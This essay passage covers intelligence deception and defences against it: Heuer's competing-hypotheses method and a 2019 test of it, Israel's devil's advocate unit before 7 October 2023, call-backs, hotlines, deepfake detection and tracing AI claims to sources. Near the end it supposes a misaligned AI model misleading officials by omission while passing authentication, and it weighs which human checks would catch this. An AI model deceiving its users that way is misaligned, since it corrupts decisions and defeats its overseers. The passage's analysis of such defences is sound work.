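In the second half of his 1981 paper, Heuer was sceptical of the two usual defences against deception, collecting more intelligence and being more alert. Better technical collection had helped US agencies answer narrow factual questions, but had contributed little to their estimates of an enemy's intentions or strategy. Alertness can help the deceiver, as when a magician's audience knows that a trick is coming and the magician uses their alertness to control where they look.

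Ben-Zvi advised giving more weight to specific reports of attack preparations and less to long-held assumptions. Heuer thought this advice was often right. But following it every time would produce more false alarms, and an analyst can't know beforehand which reports deserve the extra weight.

He had more hope for methods that make analysts compare explanations. Analysts should list every plausible hypothesis, including deception, and ask how much more likely each report would be if one were true than if another were. By this standard, the Soviet evacuation of families in October 1973 was much stronger evidence of an attack than the Egyptian troops at the canal, because an exercise could also explain the troops. Analysts should also ask what signs an attack would produce, whether they could have seen those signs, and what it means if they haven't seen them.

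Heuer tentatively suggested a counterdeception staff for questions too large for one analyst, such as whether the Soviet Union was misleading the United States about its missiles. The staff would make sure somebody worked out the case for deception. US agencies already had people looking for double agents among their sources, but nobody with a similar job among the analysts. Heuer called the staff "deception insurance" and warned against letting it become an elite or a permanent devil's advocate. He expected only modest gains.

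### Tests of competing hypotheses

Heuer later turned his advice into a procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. The analyst then drops the items that fit every hypothesis equally well and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks recommend the method.

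Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested this method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, got half a day's training in it. All 50 then had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. They knew how common each trait was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. The right answer was the tribe that was most likely under the standard rule for updating odds, with a probability of 46 per cent.

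| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training made analysts more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. The two groups were right 36 and 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

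The method has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with, which probably explains why so few of the trained analysts used the population figures. This could matter a great deal in a warning chain. Suppose nine in ten build-ups on a border are exercises and the rest precede attacks, and the reports about a new one are three times as likely if an attack is coming. An analyst who looks only at the reports will put the chance of an attack at 75 per cent, when it is 25 per cent. A government might be right to act at either figure, but it should know the correct one when it decides.

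In a questionnaire after the task, the same analysts gave probabilities for the four tribes that added up to an average of 177 per cent with the training and 154 per cent without it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100 per cent, which takes a minute, removed about a third of the error and helped more than the training did.

The experiment was small, and would have missed a true improvement of 20 percentage points about two times in three. It also gave participants the hypotheses, although one of Heuer's main concerns was that analysts fail to think of the right one. In the scenario, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so nobody was lying. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a less clear one. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment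 tested the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

Dhami and colleagues also review a 2008 study of 24 people by Paul Lehner and colleagues, in which the method reduced bias towards a first impression among people new to analysis, but not among those with experience. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had more success with a video game that showed players their own biases. One session reduced confirmation bias for at least two months, though this was measured with psychological tests, not in intelligence work.

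### What Israel changed after 1973

A commission led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the surprise of 1973. It called for the removal of Zeira and Elazar, and wanted other bodies, including the Mossad and the foreign ministry, to make their own assessments to end military intelligence's near-monopoly. According to Al Majalla, military intelligence also followed the commission's advice by creating a department in 1974 to contradict its other branches. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true".

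On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the attack plan in 2018, but the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, did not consider the threat realistic, according to its own inquiry (reported by Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a much more detailed version, known in Israel as Jericho Wall.

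Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony about Hamas's attack plan to a review panel under Roni Numa, a retired general. Most senior officers thought the plan showed what kind of force Hamas wanted to build, not what Hamas was about to do. Southern Command's worst-case scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, a much smaller assault than the plan described. In July 2022 a senior operations officer ordered preparations based on the plan, but Ynetnews reports that none followed. Nobody told Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, that the plan existed.

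Some junior intelligence staff took the plan seriously. A paper from IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes an email that a sergeant known as V sent shortly before the attack, warning that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me."

Hamas also encouraged the belief that Israel had deterred it. It stayed out of Israel's clashes in 2022 and 2023 with Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, and used protests along the border fence as cover for planting explosives. According to Magruder's principle, encouraging that belief should have worked well, since Israel already thought Hamas wanted quiet.

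### How the dissenters did

In the weeks before the attack, the army set up red teams, groups whose job is to challenge the prevailing view, and asked them whether Hamas was really deterred. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view.

According to a television report relayed in the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate department gave four warnings between 21 and 27 September 2023, two of them in papers that went to decision-makers in the army and the government. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, mainly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. This account comes from a letter he wrote after the attack, but the papers had circulated widely beforehand. NIPP (2024), a study from an American policy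 institute, counts four other documents in which Israeli intelligence services had warned of war in 2023. A fifth was due to go out on 8 October.

A department whose job is to dissent is easy to ignore because people expect it to object. Suppose it objects to 90 per cent of wrong estimates and 60 per cent of correct ones. Its objection is then only 1.5 times as likely when the estimate is wrong, and should raise a 10 per cent doubt to about 14 per cent. Commanders can therefore reasonably discount its objections. These might be more useful if each one automatically triggered a small precaution, such as posting a few extra companies on the border until somebody had answered it.

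*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes Bar-Joseph's view that conformity was worse in 2023. In 1973 many intelligence officers saw the danger and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate shared its chief's mistake. Another panel, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, surveyed 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed 80 people, according to Lappin. Israel National News reports that the panel found the army had enough good information to raise an alarm but did not analyse it properly. The inquiry into political responsibility has barely started. A bill for a state commission passed its first vote by 65 to 50 in late November, according to the Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

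One failure in fifty years cannot prove that the reforms were useless, because nobody knows how many surprises they prevented. But when the devil's advocate department faced the situation it was created for, it gave a roughly correct warning that had no effect.

AI might have helped with one part of the failure. Some senior officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. Ynetnews' sources think commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known. A system that searched old files could have linked the plan to the 2018 material, but its users would still have had to believe Hamas was capable of the attack.

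### Checking who is speaking

Authentication establishes only whether a message comes from its apparent sender. An American president who orders a nuclear strike has to identify himself with a code from a card, and launch crews compare the codes in their orders with ones they hold in a safe. A perfect copy of the president's voice would fail without the code. But if a forged report deceived the real president into ordering a strike, the order would pass.

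Diplomats ordinarily verify a caller by calling back. The hoaxer who reached Pakistan's president in 2008 failed with Condoleezza Rice because her staff checked. Calling a number already on file would probably also have exposed the impostors who fooled Dokos and Matulionis. Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also work. In July 2024 someone using a cloned voice phoned a Ferrari executive, pretending to be the company's head, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had just recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

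Such checks don't work when people are in a hurry, or when nobody acts on a failed check. The captured radio operators in the Netherlands left out their security checks, but their handlers in London carried on as before.

Digital signatures extend the idea to pictures. Some cameras and publishers now attach a signed record of an image's origin and edits. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody has altered the file since, but the scene may still have been staged. Signed photographs of Egypt's 1973 exercise would have been genuine but just as misleading as unsigned ones. A missing signature proves little, because most genuine pictures don't have one.

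### Direct lines between governments

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct text link in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis took hours to arrive. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to investigate, not to join the war. The Soviets could not have learned the purpose of the flight from satellites or radar.

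A direct line is most useful when both governments want the truth known, for instance when a third party has forged evidence of an attack. Either government can still use it to lie. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used the line to tell President Carter that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in, days after those troops had killed the Afghan leader. Governments sometimes refuse to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

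### Spotting a deepfake

People are bad at recognising deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies covering about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent, which was not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy was 57 per cent for video and 62 per cent for audio. Sarah Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that people recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, and mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time when comparing the two.

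Detection software does well on the kinds of fakes its developers trained it on, but less well on others. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024 and used them to test detectors that had scored highly on older academic collections. The freely available detectors' scores fell by about half. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists. Generators and detectors have both improved since, so these figures are only a rough guide to current performance.

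When forgeries are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly genuine videos. Suppose a ministry screens 10,000 videos a year, of which 20 are forged, and its detector catches 90 per cent of forgeries but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos. It will flag 18 forgeries and 499 genuine videos, so a flagged video has less than a 4 per cent chance of being fake. If there was already reason to think the video was as likely fake as real, the same flag raises the chance to about 95 per cent. Detectors are therefore better for checking videos already in doubt than for screening everything. A careful forger can also run a video through the available detectors and release it only when it passes.

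### Keeping sources apart and tracing claims back

Separate teams help for the same reason independent sensors do. If each of three teams has a 30 per cent chance of seeing through a deception, and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 66 per cent. If all three start from the same AI summary and so succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Teams can protect their independence by writing down their conclusions before seeing anyone else's.

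A team that reaches the right answer helps only if someone listens to it. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau, which makes its own assessments, did not accept that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department's specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. Both dissents appeared in the October estimate, but neither changed its main conclusion.

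The obvious remedy for AI errors is to trace a claim back to the raw evidence. Doing so stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and in 2002 it would have shown how much of the case for mobile weapons plants came from Curveball. But tracing takes time, and AI systems do not always cite the right source. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists graded about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent.

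If one claim in a 20-claim report is false, a reviewer who checks 5 at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. It is better to start with the claims the decision depends on. For the Chinese ship, that meant checking what cargo it carried.

Tracing cannot reveal what an AI system left out, because an omission has no source to check. To find omissions, somebody has to read raw reports that the system did not select. A reader who sees a random tenth of them has a 10 per cent chance of seeing any particular missing report, but a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one if the system has left out ten.

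### Training officers to overrule a machine

China's armed forces have written about this problem in some detail. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side used AI-assisted targeting to destroy what appeared to be the other's artillery. The targets were decoys, and by firing at them the attackers gave away their positions and lost more than half of their artillery units.

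*PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, has warned that commanders can become dependent on technology. It recommends adding deception to simulations so that officers practise recognising bad advice from a machine. Later commentary proposes war games in which instructors can see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and ask the officer why. Nobody has reported an experiment of this kind on officials. The war games would resemble one, but no results from them are public. Chinese military writing also describes goals for the armed forces, and what most units practise may lag well behind.

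Training of this kind has to measure how often officers reject good advice as well as how often they catch bad advice. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had rejected correct information. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, an officer who catches every error but also rejects one in nineteen correct answers is wrong as often as an officer who always obeys.

The US military has tried using software to detect deception. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes simulated street battles in which a program predicted the enemy's moves and looked for feints and decoys. It beat a four-person staff in 11 of 18 paired games, but a result at least that good would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Both sides had complete and accurate information about each other's positions, so the games hardly tested the program's ability to detect deception.

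### What suspicion costs

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964, less than three months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited him. The CIA's counterintelligence staff suspected Nosenko was a plant because an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that Moscow would send false defectors after him, and because Nosenko had lied about parts of his career. The CIA confined and interrogated Nosenko for more than three years, and he never confessed. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the agency later compensated him and hired him as a consultant. His first case officer, Tennent Bagley, continued to believe he was a plant.

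Heuer used the case to show that almost nothing can disprove a theory of deception once someone has adopted it. Anyone who believed Nosenko was a plant could say that the KGB had sacrificed any correct information to build trust in him, and that any wrong information was a lie. In a later essay, from 1987, Heuer described a better test, based on how much Nosenko's information had harmed the Soviet Union. Nosenko had exposed valuable Soviet operations, and Heuer concluded that he was genuine. The CIA came to suspect its own staff too, and its search for Soviet agents damaged the careers of several loyal officers, some of whom later received compensation.

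Moscow made a similar mistake. In 1943 Soviet intelligence decided that Kim Philby and its other spies from Cambridge University were probably working for Britain, partly because they had reported no important British agents in the Soviet Union. In fact, there were none. Heuer advises analysts to ask what evidence is missing, but this can mislead an analyst who expects evidence that never existed.

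Suspicion can also put peace at risk. In November 1977 President Sadat of Egypt said he was willing to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that the offer was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack, according to a study that Heuer cites. This was the opposite of Israel's mistake in 1973, when it was too confident that Egypt would not attack. The government received Sadat anyway, and the visit led to a peace treaty.

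AI gives people a new reason to reject genuine evidence. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, said that two embarrassing recordings of him were fabricated. Outside specialists judged one authentic but could not determine whether the other was. In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was AI-generated, although his press office had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

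Such denials do not always work. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians gained support by calling a real scandal misinformation when people had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected the data before convincing AI video was common, so video may now be less effective against false denials. Leaders might also use the same excuse privately to dismiss intelligence they do not want to believe. Stalin dismissed a correct warning by calling its source a "disinformer", and a leader can now call an intercepted recording a deepfake.

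Doubt does much less harm when there is a quick way to resolve it. A call-back can establish within minutes who was speaking. The CIA spent years trying to determine whether Nosenko was honest, because no single check could settle the question.

### Which defences have the best evidence

The ranking below is a judgement of how good the evidence is that each defence works. The last column refers to the four AI routes: forgery, a corrupted system, honest error and a misaligned model.

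| Defence | Evidence that it works | AI routes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Good: they contradicted the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 | All four, if people can see the data without going through AI |
| Authentication and call-backs | Fairly good, when staff use them | Forgery, but only impersonation |
| Tracing claims to raw evidence | Some: it stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship | Corruption, error and misalignment, but not omissions |
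| Direct lines | Some: a few crises, including 1967 | All four, if the belief concerns the other government and it answers honestly |
| Separate teams | Mixed: correct dissent in 2002, which had no effect | All four, if the teams do not share an AI system |
| Deepfake detection | Weak outside the laboratory | Forgery, but only of recordings and images |
| Training to overrule machines | Very little | Corruption, error and misalignment |
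| Competing hypotheses | Poor: no gain in accuracy in the 2019 test | All four in principle |
| Devil's advocates and red teams | Poor: both failed in 2023 | All four in principle |

The defences near the top have been tested less rigorously. The evidence for them is mostly a handful of incidents that ended well, whereas a randomised experiment tested the analysis of competing hypotheses and several inquiries examined Israel's dissenters. Nobody has run a controlled trial of hotlines, and if a call-back fails because the deceiver controls the phone system, the failure may never be discovered.

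A misaligned model is the hardest of the four to defend against. Authentication would confirm that its briefing came from the ministry's own system, and a deepfake detector would have nothing to examine. Tracing would catch its false claims but miss what it left out. The remaining safeguard is to have some people read raw evidence that the model has not selected, but this is slow, expensive work that governments hope to hand over to AI.
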